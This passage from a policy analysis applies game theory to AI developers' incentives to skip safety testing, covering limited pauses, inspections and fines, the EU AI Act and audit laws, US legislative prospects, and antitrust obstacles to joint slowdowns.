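Plan C depends on a conditional commitment. Its careful companies must pause together at the critical point, when a small lead may be worth more than ever and each company may have unreleased models that the others cannot see. If they have not agreed beforehand on what would trigger the pause and how to check it, they would have to negotiate both in the last months of a race.

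Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has argued for a middle course, in which a developer pauses for a limited time and resumes if no one follows. The case for this is strongest when all the developers are stuck skipping the tests and face the same choice with every new generation of models. Each then scores −3 per round. A developer that went back to testing alone for one round would lose 1 more. If two others then joined it and all three kept testing for ten more rounds, it would gain 3 per round, or 30 in total. The attempt is therefore worth making if the chance of that outcome exceeds 1 in 30.

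A limited pause is also more convincing than a promise. The developer gives something up, which answers Marcus's complaint about Anthropic, and rivals can see it happen. But rivals can also wait it out, especially if they know when it ends, and each would prefer that two of the others follow instead. In a race for a market or a decisive lead, the loss from pausing might be far more than 1. Anthropic's six-week delay was not this kind of pause, because Amodei attached no condition to it, but it may show how rivals respond to a visible delay.

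### Inspections and fines

So far a broken promise has cost a developer only what its rivals do in return. An outside authority can add a penalty. Suppose it detects a skip with probability d and then imposes a fine F. A developer's net saving from a skip falls from s to s − dF. Complying is dominant once

d × F > s.

If skipping saves a developer 1, a fine of 4 deters it when the authority detects more than a quarter of skips, and a fine of 10 deters it when the authority detects more than a tenth. Such a fine removes both universal skipping and free-riding, whether or not anyone knows T. An assurance contract needs enforcement to do all of this.

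Smaller penalties also help if the developers are not already stuck. The table shows the best symmetric equilibrium of the running example for different expected fines.

| Expected fine, d × F | Chance that each developer skips | Chance of harm | Is universal skipping still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 14% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 23% | 8% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 17% | 4% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 12% | 1% | Yes |
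| More than 1 | 0% | 0% | No |

The fine has to be larger if inspectors make mistakes. If there is a probability e that they wrongly punish a developer that complied, the condition becomes (d − e) × F > s, because a developer can now be fined even if it complies. The fine must also be larger when the market is worth more. When the five developers compete for a market worth 6, as in the earlier example, a developer that skips alone gains 5.8 before any harm. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 11.6.

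Audits mainly raise d, the chance of detection. Under an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315, a developer can no longer rely on being the only one who knows what it left out. The European Union's AI Act affects both d and the fine. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and it allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €60 billion, the maximum is €1.8 billion. If the developer has an even chance of escaping detection, its expected fine is at most €900 million, so skipping the work pays whenever the earlier release is worth more than that.

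A power to block a model's release, as in Amodei's proposal, does not have to be weighed against the prize in this way, because a developer that cannot sell an untested model gains nothing from finishing it early. The power is less effective if the company can already use the model internally to speed up research, which is presumably why Amodei wants the rules to cover internal use.

None of this helps if a developer can satisfy the law without doing the work. Mowshowitz sees no obvious way to specify a risk report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic could not game. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its own policy, and he takes this as evidence that companies will write one document to satisfy the law and follow another. The inspectors' independence matters for the same reason. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* asks who selects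 the embedded evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

In a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to cooperate if the others do, better detection can give developers the assurance they need even without a fine. Detection alone would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer gains by defecting whatever the others do. But where frameworks contain release clauses, an inspector who reports that one developer has defected may free the others to do the same, unless a penalty comes quickly enough to make that unattractive.

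The United States is not close to adopting compulsory rules of this kind. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November 2026 elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower bipartisan measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting. Those would raise the chance of detecting a skip but would not add a fine.

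### Agreements among competitors

An agreement to slow down may break the law. The Tribune asks whether American antitrust law would obstruct "cartel-like behaviour" by large companies that together restrict production. A joint pause looks much like a cartel from outside, because competitors agree to release fewer or later products, customers wait longer, and each company avoids the cost of keeping up with the rest. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace because it is more profitable than racing, so even sincere concern about disaster would be hard to distinguish from a wish for higher profits.

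Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

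The commitments in this section carry different levels of legal risk. Agreeing on a method of testing, or sharing what the tests find about a dangerous flaw, leaves each company free to decide what to release and when, and courts usually treat common standards more leniently than limits on output. An assurance contract to pause is much riskier, because its purpose is to make each company's output depend on the others'. A company that publishes its own policy without consulting its rivals takes less risk. Legal risk may be one reason the conditions in the companies' frameworks are so vague, although none of them has given it as the reason.

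A government can remove most of the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law has made no agreement with its competitors. Congress could also exempt a specified agreement from antitrust law, with officials supervising the talks and a date after which the companies must compete again. Amodei's second step, in which governments and industry set the pace together, would probably need either a legal limit or an exemption. The exemption would also have to cover verification, because developers that check whether their rivals have paused will learn a great deal about those rivals' plans.
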